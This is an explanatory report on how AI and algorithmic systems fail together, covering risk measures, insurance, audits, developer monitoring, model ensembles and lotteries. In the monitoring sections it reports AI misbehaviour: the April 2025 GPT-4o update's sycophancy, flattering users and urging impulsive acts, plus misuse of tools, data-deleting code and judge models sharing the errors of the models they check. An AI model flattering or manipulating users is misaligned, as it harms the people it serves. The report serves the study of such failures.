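A class's contribution depends on when it fails as well as how badly. If card blocks had their own data feed, with a separate 1% chance of failing, they would still lose $20 million in a year when that feed failed. But their contribution would fall to about $1 million, because they would rarely fail in the same years as credit limits. Economists apply a similar idea, called marginal expected shortfall, to how a bank fares when the whole market crashes.

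The accuracy of the division depends on how well the lender knows what its systems share. A lender that did not know about the common data feed would get both the total and the contributions wrong.

### What American bank supervisors expect

In 2011, American supervisors told banks to consider the risk from their models in aggregate as well as individually, and warned that shared assumptions, data and methods could cause several models to fail together. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced that document with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which they expect to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

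Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* reports that the revised guidance excludes generative and agentic AI but covers other AI models. It would therefore apply to a conventional model that sets credit limits at a large bank, but not to a language-model agent doing the same job. regreport.info's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes one of the agencies, the FDIC, as saying that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that supervisors will not criticise banks for departing from it. A bank would therefore face no criticism under this guidance for never adding up the exposure of its AI decisions.

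### How insurers treat shared AI losses

Insurers have a more direct reason to add up exposure, because one fault can bring claims from many clients at once, which they call accumulation. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million loss from AI. The expected total is $10 million. If the losses are independent, the worst 1% of years average about $19 million. If half the clients use one model that fails for all of them in 1% of years, the expected total is still $10 million, but the worst 1% of years average $505 million. An insurer that set its premiums from average claims would charge the same in both cases.

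Insurers can limit their total exposure to a natural disaster by spreading their clients over many regions, but that does not work for AI failures if clients on every continent use the same model. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re warns in a white paper that faults in widely used models could cause losses across industries and countries, and that these losses are hard to estimate with existing methods, according to Insurance Business' *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*. Another broker, Lockton Re, and the AI insurance company Armilla advise insurers to check which models their clients share and how carefully each client manages its own risks, according to Asia Insurance Review. They add that past claims are a weaker guide to future ones because updates change AI systems quickly.

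Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen published a report on these risks in November 2026. It distinguishes concentration, where clients depend on the same provider, model or infrastructure, from correlation, where separate systems fail in similar ways because their data, design or decision logic are alike (Cueto, *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together*, 2026). An insurer could find much of the concentration by asking clients to name their suppliers, but would miss the correlation, since models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

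The Zurich report sorts AI risks into four zones by how well people understand them and how far losses could spread. The first zone holds limited losses with clear causes, which existing insurance can in principle cover. The second holds faults that have an identifiable cause but affect many companies at once, and probably includes errors like Equifax's. The third holds errors that are hard to explain or to assign liability for, and the fourth holds systemic risks whose scale and causes nobody can reliably determine in advance. For the largest losses, the report suggests governments and insurers may need to share the cost, as they do in some schemes for terrorism and natural catastrophes.

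The evidence behind these zones is mostly expert opinion. According to Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026), the researchers interviewed 50 people, 36 of them Zurich executives, and did not measure how often systemic AI failures occur or what they cost. One of the report's examples, the 2024 outage in which a faulty security update disabled about 8.5 million devices, did not directly involve AI.

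The report lists higher premiums, lower coverage limits and new exclusions among the possible early signs that a risk is becoming uninsurable. It is unclear how far this has gone. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four policies to help build an American market for AI insurance. But Cueto cites an August 2026 Reuters report that insurers including QBE, MSIG and Beazley were mostly clarifying how their cyber policies apply to AI, rather than excluding it.

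### Missing data and harms without a price

An expected shortfall is less precise than it looks because it depends on the chance of a fault that may never have occurred. In the two-state portfolio, lowering that chance from 1% to 0.1% a year cuts the expected shortfall from $50 million to $5.5 million. Ten years of records would hardly help an analyst tell which chance is right, because they would probably contain no fault in either case.

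Nagaraj and Lee regard replacing their illustrative parameters with real ones as an unsolved problem. Their formula can still help calculate the loss from an assumed fault, but the assumption has to come from another source.

Other harms are hard to express in dollars. Nagaraj and Lee argue that AI agents have nothing quite like bank capital, because a reserve of money can make up for a financial loss but can't make leaked records private again. They also see no defensible exchange rate between a leaked record, a lost dollar and a broken rule, so they recommend a separate limit for each kind of harm, with an especially strict one for irreversible harm.

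A risk limit has to account for the number of decisions. In one simulation, human review reduced the chance of an irreversible payment to about 0.066% per session, which was within the tolerance of 0.1%. At that rate, a million sessions a year would still result in about 660 irreversible payments.

The result also depends on whose losses the organisation counts. An expected shortfall based on the lender's accounts would leave out nearly all of the $62 million that its customers lost while waiting for corrected limits.

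### The mortgage ratings before 2008

Before the 2008 financial crisis, rating agencies gave their highest ratings to many securities backed by American mortgages. Banks had divided pools of loans or bonds into layers, and investors in the safest layer would lose money only after losses had wiped out the layers below it. That layer's safety depended heavily on how likely the borrowers were to default together.

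Suppose a pool has 100 equal loans, each with a 5% chance of default, and a safe layer that loses money only if more than 20 of them default. If defaults are independent, the chance of a loss to the safe layer is about one in 50 million. But suppose there is a 5% chance that house prices fall across the country, and that each loan's chance of default is 40% if they do and about 3.2% if they don't. Each loan still has a 5% chance of default overall, but the safe layer now loses money about one time in 20.

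The rating agencies assumed some correlation between defaults, but far too little. Their data came largely from years in which house prices had risen in most of the country, so they had little evidence of what a nationwide fall would do. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities to which Moody's had given its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

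Besides misjudging correlation, the agencies underestimated the average chance of default because lenders had made many bad loans. The banks that issued the securities also paid for the ratings. But an estimate of an AI system's error correlation could be too low for the same reason as the agencies' estimate if it is based on several good years.

### Stress scenarios

In a stress test, an organisation assumes a particular fault and works out what it would cost, without needing to know how likely the fault is. The imaginary lender could take a copy of its data on four million accounts, label monthly pay as weekly pay, and run its model. Suppose the model raises 15% of the credit limits by an average of $2,000, which creates $1.2 billion of extra credit. If customers use a quarter of this before the lender notices, and fail to repay a tenth of what they use, the lender loses $30 million.

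Reverse stress testing starts with a failure and works backwards to what could cause it. If the lender could not survive a loss of $120 million, it could still survive the income fault alone, but not in a recession in which customers used twice as much of the extra credit and defaulted on twice as large a share of it. Nagaraj and Lee consider this method especially important for AI agents because nobody can list all the dangerous scenarios in advance.

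They also recommend comparing two estimates of the total risk. One is built up from what each agent can do and which controls limit it. The other is a statistical forecast from general indicators, such as how many agents share a model and how long they work between human checks. A gap between the estimates suggests that the indicators miss something that drives the risk. Agreement is less informative, because both estimates may leave out the same fault.

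Stress tests cover only the scenarios someone thinks of, and an organisation that profits from a system may choose mild ones. They also give a cost without a probability, which is hard to weigh against the savings from automation. The lender can still calculate how often a fault would have to occur to cancel those savings. If the model saves $2 million a year, a fault that costs $30 million cancels the savings only if it occurs more often than once in 15 years. A manager who can't estimate the probability may still be able to judge whether it is above or below that threshold. For the $120 million loss, the same calculation gives once in 60 years, but that figure isn't a safe guide because a lender that has failed cannot make up the loss from later savings.

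## Finding errors that no single decision reveals

A stress test estimates the harm from a fault that someone has imagined. An organisation has to look at real decisions to find the faults nobody has imagined, and the obvious way is to have experienced staff read some of them. Suppose the imaginary lender's model refuses a higher limit to a self-employed designer because her income dipped in two of the last six months. A reviewer would probably approve that decision. The next refusal, of a wedding photographer, has an equally sensible explanation. If self-employed customers with uneven incomes repay as reliably as salaried ones, both refusals are part of the same mistake, but neither file contains other customers' repayments, so a reviewer could read a thousand such files one at a time and approve them all.

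A population-level audit looks for patterns across many decisions that nobody could see in any one of them.

### Accurate about costs, wrong about illness

American health systems use risk scores to choose patients for programmes that offer dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, they apply such tools to about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used algorithm at a large academic hospital. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and those between the 55th and 97th were referred to their own doctors, who considered whether they should join.

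The researchers had scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients and could link them to medical records and insurance claims. They compared patients with the same score, who should have been equally ill if the score measured need equally well for both groups. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than White patients with the same score.

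To estimate the effect on the programme, the researchers replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The algorithm predicted medical costs without using race, and its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients cost $35,541 in the following year and White patients $34,059. An auditor who checked the predictions against actual costs would have found little wrong. But Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, because they received less care. When Obermeyer and colleagues trained one new algorithm to predict costs and another to predict flare-ups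 of chronic conditions, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group with the first and 26.7% with the second.

The study also has direct evidence on case-by-case review, because doctors had a say in who joined. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, a difference chance could easily explain, while choosing those with the most predicted illnesses would have produced 26.9%. Eligibility rules also affected enrolment, so the doctors were not wholly responsible, but reading individual files did little to correct the pattern.

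This bias shows that the choice of what to check can matter more than the number of checks. Because the bias was steady, it provides no evidence about sudden faults or bad years.

### How many decisions to check

The simplest audit takes a random sample of decisions, establishes the right answer for each, and counts the errors. The EU's database of moderation decisions can't supply an error rate because it doesn't record the right answers.

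Suppose the lender wants to know whether an update has raised its error rate from p₁ to p₂. The number of decisions it has to check before the update, and again after it, is about:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% if nothing has changed, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. For a rise from 1% to 1.5%, n is about 7,700. The lender's 100 reviewers, at 40 cases a day each, would need about two days for each sample. Larger faults can be detected with much smaller samples. If an update made 15% of limits wrong, checking about 100 decisions from before the update and 100 from after it would almost certainly reveal the fault.

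A rise in errors is much harder to detect when it affects only a small group. If the group is 1% of customers, a plain random sample has to include about 770,000 decisions to contain 7,700 from the group, and reviewing a sample that size would take nine months for each side of the update. That sample is large enough only if the lender counts the group's errors separately. If the lender looks only at the overall rate, it has to distinguish 1% from 1.005%, and n rises to about 62 million, more decisions than it makes in a year. A lender that knows which group to worry about can instead draw all 7,700 decisions from that group.

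### Outcomes that arrive late or never

If bad debts take a year to appear, an audit based on them evaluates last year's model, which the lender may have replaced several times since. Missed first payments appear sooner, but they are a stand-in for bad debts, as costs were for illness, and may be less reliable for some customers than for others.

Other outcomes are never observed because of the decision itself, as when a refused customer never gets the chance to repay. This kind of missing data is called selective labels. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reviews the problem and cites research in which tests on approved applicants misrepresented how accurate and fair credit algorithms were for all applicants. In medicine, the same problem is called verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that estimates of a diagnostic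 test's accuracy can be wrong if only selected patients go on to have the definitive test.

Suppose the lender approves 80% of applicants and 97% of those repay. The share of all applicants who would have repaid is then between 77.6%, if none of the refused applicants would have repaid, and 97.6%, if all of them would have. The lender can narrow this range if refused applicants would repay at the same rate as approved ones with the same recorded data. But earlier decision-makers may have known things that weren't recorded, such as how an applicant sounded on the telephone. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that in such cases the data may support only a range.

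Retraining can make the problem worse. In an example from *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), a model accepts only one type of applicant, and every accepted applicant turns out well. Each round of retraining pushes the model towards the most extreme setting available, because the data never include a case that could count against it.

Comparing groups only among accepted people can also mislead. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) calls this the naive approach and instead fills in the missing outcomes with predictions, which helps only to the extent that the predictions are accurate. The surest remedy is to approve a random selection of the customers the model would refuse. If the lender grants 1,000 such increases and 15% of the customers default, it can estimate the default rate to within about two percentage points. At $1,000 per default, this costs $150,000,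 and some customers end up with debts they can't repay.

### Checking continuously

Audits before and after an update won't catch a data feed that breaks between updates. The lender could repeat its test every month, but if each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year when nothing changes is 46%.

Sequential tests let an auditor check the results as often as she likes. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) uses one that works like a bet that something is wrong. A simple version for the lender starts with a score of 1. Each wrong decision multiplies the score by 1.5, and each right one multiplies it by 0.995. If the error rate is still 1%, the bet is fair and the average score stays at 1, so the chance that the score *ever* reaches 20 is at most one in 20. If the rate rises to 1.5%, the score reaches 20 after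 roughly 3,000 checked decisions on average. This is fewer than the earlier calculation required, mainly because the lender treats the old rate of 1% as known.

The weakness is that a long good period drives the score close to zero, so a later rise in errors takes much longer to show. Since the 1950s, factories have used a variant called the CUSUM chart, which keeps the score from falling below its starting point and so reacts faster to a new fault. However, it will raise a false alarm if it runs for long enough.

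### Matched cases and hidden groups

If a lender suspects that a particular attribute matters, it can run the model on pairs of applications that differ in nothing else. For example, one applicant might be salaried and the other self-employed, with the same income, savings and debts. The lender doesn't have to wait to see who repays, and case difficulty doesn't distort the comparison because both applications are equally hard. If the attribute changes one decision in 100, 300 pairs give a 95% chance of finding at least one changed decision.

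Paired tests detect unequal treatment of the same facts, but they don't show which treatment is right. They also miss disparities that arise through attributes other than the one being changed. The hospital algorithm did not use race as an input, so changing a patient's recorded race would not have changed its output. Outsiders often have no better option. Obermeyer and colleagues note that such studies can document a disparity but rarely explain it.

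Other methods search for groups that nobody has named in advance. Multiaccuracy requires a model's predictions to be right on average in every group from a large collection, such as all combinations of age, region and type of work. Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, also requires them to be right on average among members of each group who receive the same prediction. Suppose a lender's model predicts a 2% chance of default for half of all seasonal workers and 10% for the other half, when the true chance is 6% for all of them. The model satisfies multiaccuracy for seasonal workers because its average prediction is right, but it fails multicalibration, and the lender gives too much credit to the first half and too little to the second.

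To run the search, the lender trains a second model to predict, from customers' attributes, how far off the first model's predictions will be. It then tests the second model on fresh data. If the second model can predict the errors, the customers with the largest predicted errors are a badly served group. The lender corrects the predictions for that group and repeats the search until the second model can no longer predict the errors.

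Among many groups, some will look bad by chance. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 59,049 groups if each attribute can be yes, no or either. Testing each group at the 5% level would raise almost 3,000 false alarms even if the model treated everyone equally well. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, prevents most of them. With the correction, detecting a rise from 1% to 1.5% in one group takes a sample of about 33,000 instead of about 7,700. That increase is large, but small relative to the number of tests.

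No correction helps with an attribute that the lender doesn't record. If seasonal work isn't in its data, the search can find seasonal workers only through something related, such as large deposits every summer. The choice of outcome matters too. The hospital algorithm was well calibrated by race when the outcome was cost, so a search that used cost would have missed the disparity in illness.

### People whom every system fails

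*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) proposes detecting systemic exclusion and similar failures with a table that has a row for each person, a column for each system and a mark for each failure. If every cell in a row is marked, all the systems failed that person. The auditor compares the share of such rows with the share expected if the systems failed independently, as in Bommasani and colleagues' earlier measure.

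Toups and colleagues applied this to commercial services from companies including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, using three services for each task and 11 datasets of images, speech and text. On a dataset of spoken digits, the three services failed on 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2% of recordings. If these failures had been independent, all three services would have failed on 2.7% of the recordings, but they all failed on 12.9%.

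From 2020 to 2022, improvements to the services rarely fixed the cases that all of them got wrong. Such cases made up 27% of the errors that an improving service could have fixed, but only about 10% of those it did fix. In one year, Amazon's service for judging the tone of a text reduced its error rate on one dataset by 2.5 percentage points. Among the texts that both rivals got wrong, it corrected 78 errors and made 78 new ones, so the number of texts that all three got wrong did not change.

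These services are old, and some recordings may have been unclear. Toups and colleagues chose not to adjust for difficulty because a case that is hard for one kind of system may be easy for another, or for a person. Their comparison of skin-disease models with dermatologists supports this choice. Overall, the dermatologists' results matched one another more often than the models' did, but only the models' results matched more often on darker skin than on lighter skin. An audit of any single model would have missed this difference.

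The method requires decisions from several organisations about the same people. A regulator could collect them, but in lending it would also need to know whether each applicant would have repaid, and that information is missing for anyone every lender refused.

### Pooling complaints

People affected by a decision know things the organisation does not. Few patients appeal an insurer's denial, but Medicare Advantage insurers received about 470,000 appeals in 2024. Together, these could reveal a pattern.

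Dai and colleagues compare each group's share of complaints with its share of the population. If a group makes up 10% of customers but 20% of complainants, it is overrepresented by a factor of two. It may have suffered more harm, or it may just complain more readily. If the test shows overrepresentation by at least a factor β, and the group is at most b times as ready to report harm as the average, then:

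relative risk ≥ β / b

For β = 1.75 and b = 1.25, the group's rate of harm is at least 1.4 times the average. The data can establish β, but b is an assumption.

Dai and colleagues replayed the American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after Covid-19 vaccination. They tested 29 groups defined by age and sex, and corrected for the number of groups. Their betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on March 23, 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241, on May 8. Both groups turned out to be at higher risk. The researchers knew from hindsight which side effect to look for.

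A second test used American mortgage data from 2019, in which journalists had already found racial disparities. Dai and colleagues simulated complaints, because nobody had collected any from these applicants, and looked for groups that lenders often refused despite healthy levels of debt. At the lowest threshold, the betting test raised its first alarm after about 400 to 640 reports, depending on who complained, and at the highest after 4,600 to 16,400. When people with worse finances complained more, alarms came sooner but tended to identify groups that had suffered less. With one faster but less rigorous test, the first group flagged was sometimes hardly worse off than average.

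The method can't detect harm that nobody reports. It also compares groups, so it misses a fault that affects everyone equally, because each group's share of complaints stays the same. The warning sign of such a fault is a rise in the total number of complaints.

Informal complaints already have some effect, but Dai, Raji and colleagues wrote in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) that they knew of no public system in mainstream use that pools individual reports about an AI system and acts on them. Social media is a poor substitute because it favours funny or outrageous problems. Their main example, an update to ChatGPT, was both funny and outrageous.

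### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Users complained that it had encouraged people to stop taking their medication.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an update made one of its models more sycophantic. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One of them rewarded the model in training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

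Automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy as the problem and were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. It released the update because the users had responded well.

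The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, much less time than the Equifax error, but restoring the model could not undo advice that people had already followed.

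A larger trial would not have helped, because it would have measured more precisely how much people liked the answers, and people often like flattery. A reviewer who saw only one agreeable reply might also have approved it. The testers' vague unease was the best warning available. OpenAI has since promised to block launches over such concerns even when the metrics are good. That policy will sometimes delay a harmless update, and the company has not published how often testers' doubts prove unfounded.

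### Monitoring by AI developers

AI developers now use models to examine far more conversations than people could read. Before releasing a model, OpenAI takes recent conversations with an older one, has the new model write the next reply, and uses another model to grade that reply. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested this method on about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of misbehaviour (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, 2026).

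When a misbehaviour's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 84% of cases. Its forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming the previous model's rates would stay the same, partly because many of them barely changed. The largest miss concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model pointlessly uses its web search tool as a calculator. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. Most large errors arose because the simulated tools did not behave like the real ones. With a perfect copy of the real environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

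The study left out business accounts, coding agents and the interface companies use to build ChatGPT's models into their own systems. It would therefore exclude a lender's use of one of these models to set credit limits, and the lender may learn little about its own decisions from the measured rates.

Outsiders can try a similar method on public data. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) used about 100,000 conversations that volunteers shared in 2023 and 2024. In a sample of that size, a behaviour has to occur about three times per 100,000 replies to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once. The predicted rates were usually off by a factor of three or four, which is accurate enough to be useful when rates range from one in 100,000 to one in ten. For misbehaviour linked to agents that use tools, the errors were about 37 times larger.

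These methods mostly count known problems. Sheahan (2026) looked for unknown ones in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* by having models examine conversations in which the user's mood got worse. Such conversations were about twice as likely to contain breaches of OpenAI's rules for its models. In one, the user's request was ambiguous, and ChatGPT wrote a spreadsheet program that deleted whole rows of their data. In another, it ended eight replies in a row with the same unnecessary question, which would have been harmless if asked only once. The method is much less suited to finding errors that please people, so it might well have missed the flattery of April 2025.

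In *Who's in Charge?*, an Anthropic study of a related problem, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. They found severe potential for this in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. According to The Decoder, the rate for distorted beliefs was about one in 1,300, and milder forms of distortion appeared in one in 50 to 70. At 100 million conversations a day, one in 1,300 is about 77,000 a day. These figures measure potential for harm, not confirmed harm.

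A grading model's mistakes also distort the estimate more when the problem is rare. Suppose a behaviour occurs in 35 of every 100,000 replies, and the grading model catches every case but wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000. It then flags about 135 of every 100,000 replies, about 100 of them harmless, so the estimated rate is almost four times the true rate.

Missed errors are harder to notice than false alarms. Sheahan found that weaker models made worse judges, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that even a strong judge may share the mistakes of the model it checks. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI models over competitors' models. They got almost the same ranking with another judge, but that judge was also an OpenAI model.

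A larger sample does not reveal errors that a model and its judge share. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* recommends calibrating each pair of model and judge against known correct answers. For the lender, that means having people check some decisions on which the two models agree, as well as those on which they disagree.

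## Reducing correlation and limiting the damage

An audit finds a shared error only after it has begun. A lender can prepare for undetected errors in two ways. It can use several models or add some randomness to its decisions, so that fewer decisions go wrong together. Or it can accept that some errors will be shared and limit how many decisions each one affects.

### Several models instead of one

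A lender with three models can have them vote on every account or give each model a third of the accounts. Voting corrects a mistake made by only one model, while dividing the accounts limits one model's fault to its third.

Recent tests of voting are mostly discouraging. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. But models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so the wrong option often won the vote. Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, tried every combination of three models from a pool of 30, and the vote beat the best of the three in only 10% of combinations. That comparison favors the single model, because the best model is chosen using the same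 answers it is scored on. When Kim picked the best model on half of the questions and compared it with the vote on the other half, the vote won in 19% of combinations.

Adding models to a vote reduces errors only up to a point. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) analyses models whose errors depend on a hidden score that they partly share. If each model is wrong 10% of the time and all of them share half of the variation in the score, even an unlimited number of votes leaves 3.5% of answers wrong. If they share all of it, 10% of answers are wrong, the same as with one model.

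Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, sets out a simpler limit. A system that always returns one of its models' answers can't be right when every model is wrong. If β is the share of questions on which all of them fail, then:

accuracy ≤ 1 − β

For 67 models, β was 5.2% on a set of 330 mathematics questions. That was only 17 questions, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

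Correlations between pairs of models do not determine β. For example, three models might each be wrong on half of all questions, with no correlation between any two. If their errors are fully independent, all three fail on 12.5% of questions. But β is 25% if all three fail on one quarter of the questions and a different model fails alone on each of the other quarters. It is zero if a different pair fails on each of three quarters and no model fails on the last. On Chen's mathematics questions, a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted a β of 2.1%, less than half the actual rate.

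Voting works better when the models are about equally good and fail on different cases. Chen found that a varied group of models beat repeated answers from one model when quality was matched. *Unified Multi-Task Relevance Modeling for E-Commerce* (2026) reports that three differently built models corrected one another's mistakes, and two of them disagreed on 14.2% of test examples. But *Diversity Matters* (2026) points out that weaker models may outvote a stronger one when they share errors. If a lender has a model that errs on 5% of accounts and adds two that both err on the same 15%, the vote will be wrong on 15%.

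All these tests measure average accuracy, but the lender may care more about its worst month. If a vendor's update makes one of three models misread a type of payslip, the other two can outvote it. That protection may be worth having even if voting doesn't improve accuracy in ordinary months. It fails when the fault is in something all three models share, such as a mislabelled income field.

### The price of variety

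Dividing the accounts offers similar protection, and its cost is easier to calculate. Say the best model is normally wrong on 1% of a million decisions a year, the second best is wrong on 1.5%, and each error costs $100. Giving half of the decisions to the second model adds 2,500 errors, or $250,000 a year.

Each model also has an independent 1% chance per year of a fault that makes half of its decisions wrong. With one model, the fault costs about $50 million. With two, a fault in one costs about $25 million, but one or the other has a fault in about 2% of years, so the average yearly loss is still about $500,000. The lender therefore pays $250,000 a year to halve its worst losses, except in the one year in 10,000 when both models fail. That is worth paying if a $50 million loss would force the lender to close, but not if the lender could easily absorb it.

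Using different information may reduce shared errors more than using a different vendor. In *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023), Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues argue that people should have several routes to an opportunity, partly because any single test will overlook some able people. A test restricts people most when passing it is the only way to get many opportunities. A lender could look at rent payments as well as credit history, or treat a bureau's score as one factor instead of a cutoff. Both would take more work, and applicants might have to reveal more about themselves.

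### Several models from one dataset

Lenders that want independent models may have only one set of records to train them on. *Monoculture Robust Learning*, a theoretical paper by Lee Cohen, Jon Kleinberg and Omer Reingold, examines whether one dataset can yield k accurate models that are rarely all wrong about the same person.

Let q be the chance that a newly trained model misjudges a particular applicant. If k lenders train on k separate datasets, they all misjudge her with probability q^k. If they share one dataset, another training run may avoid an error caused by a random choice in training, such as the order of the records, but it will not help if the records themselves are misleading about people like her.

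The main result covers training methods whose prediction for her depends mostly on the random choices. More exactly, two runs that make the same random choices on different datasets must give her the same prediction with probability at least 1 − s. If q is below one half, then with probability at least 1 − √s over the choice of dataset:

chance that all k models fail her ≤ (2q + √s)^k

Stability between datasets can produce variety because it leaves the random choices as the main cause of error, and those differ from run to run. With q = 10%, s = 1% and five models, the bound is 0.24%, and it holds for at least 90% of datasets. With five separate datasets, the figure would be one in 100,000.

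The main practical obstacle is the amount of data required, which grows roughly with 1/s². When s is 1%, that is a factor of around 10,000, whereas giving each of five models its own dataset takes only five times as much data as one model needs. According to the paper, splitting the data is therefore the better choice unless a lender needs the stability for other reasons.

No training method can supply information that the data lack. If one applicant in 10,000 belongs to an unusual group, a dataset of 10,000 people has a 37% chance of containing nobody from it, and every model trained on that dataset may then reject the group's qualified members. With 50,000 people, the chance is 0.7%. Splitting the smaller dataset between two models still leaves a 37% chance that neither model's data include anyone from the group.

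A shared foundation model can cause the same problem. It can lead every lender that builds on it to misjudge the same applicant, even if each lender trains on its own data.

These results are theorems about yes-or-no decisions, with no experiments on real lending. They also address the risk that several lenders fail the same person, so they do little to protect a single lender from a bad month.

### Lotteries near the cutoff

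Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, propose randomising the decisions a model is least certain about. With 1,000 applicants for 250 places, one version of their method gives 125 places to the applicants with the highest scores. The next 250 applicants enter a draw for the other 125, with better odds for higher scores. An applicant ranked just below 250th, whom a strict ranking would reject, has roughly an even chance. If five organisations use the same scores but hold separate draws, all five reject that applicant about 3% of the time instead of always.

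In one set of simulations, a lottery of this kind lowered the expected success rate of the people selected by about two percentage points. When there were more than two decision-makers, the lottery reduced the share of people rejected by all of them by over 20%. Jain and colleagues also used Swiss records from 2003 to simulate choosing a quarter of unemployed people for extra help. Without a lottery, about 63% of those chosen had actually stayed unemployed for at least a year. A lottery among people near the cutoff lowered this share by 0.8 percentage points.

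Lotteries reduce exclusion only when one person can win several places, as with interviews or credit cards but not jobs. In those cases, separate draws spread the places among more people instead of giving them all to the same ones.

Some research funders already draw winners at random from all proposals above a quality threshold. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) lists the European Research Council, the British Academy and the Volkswagen Foundation among them, and objects that a proposal can win even though a clearly better one loses. Guaranteeing places for the highest-scoring proposals reduces this problem but does not remove it.

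The moral case comes from the philosopher John Broome, who holds that people with equal claims to something indivisible should have equal chances of getting it. He also finds it implausible that someone with an only slightly weaker claim should have no chance. Hedden and Raghavan reply that Broome gives no argument for extending the principle to unequal claims, and that fairness may simply require choosing the person with the strongest claim. Their reply is weaker near a cutoff, where the model often can't identify that person.

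Lotteries may also be unpopular. In a survey of 357 people, *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024) found that respondents disliked both choosing at random between models that disagreed about someone and picking one model arbitrarily. They preferred a human decision-maker. Jain and colleagues themselves rule out lotteries in criminal justice, where each defendant's case should stand on its own.

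A lottery does little to protect a lender from faults in its own system. If a broken data feed lowers every self-employed customer's score, the lottery will draw from the wrong group of people.

### Freight agents with the same favourite

*When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) tested both kinds of remedy in a simulated freight market. Fifty AI agents, each acting for a company with goods to move, chose among 20 carriers every day for 30 days. Each agent listed its top three carriers in order, and its load went to the first with room. Carriers earned ratings from completed deliveries and raised their prices when they had to turn loads away.

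On the first day, the most popular carrier received between 14 and 37 of the 50 first choices, depending on the run. In one run it was the cheapest of the highly reliable carriers, so each choice was sensible by itself, but the carrier could not serve everyone. By the end of the month, the share of first choices going to the three most popular carriers had fallen from 79% to 42%, compared with 18% under random choice. Choices spread out mostly because full carriers turned loads away. Rising prices sped this up, but at customers' expense, as the average price rose by about 80%.

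Ezaki and colleagues then changed one feature at a time. Over a larger set of runs, the top three carriers' final share averaged 46%. Showing agents how much room each carrier had left cut that share to 29% and doubled the customers' net benefit. Mixing models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google cut it only to 41%, a difference that could be due to chance. The three companies' models favoured the same carrier on the first day, so mixing them added little variety.

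Markets in which every agent used Claude never stayed concentrated, so the choice of model still had some effect. The study could have missed a modest benefit from mixing because it tested this only five times. All the agents used the same prompt template, and companies that designed their own agents might make more varied choices.

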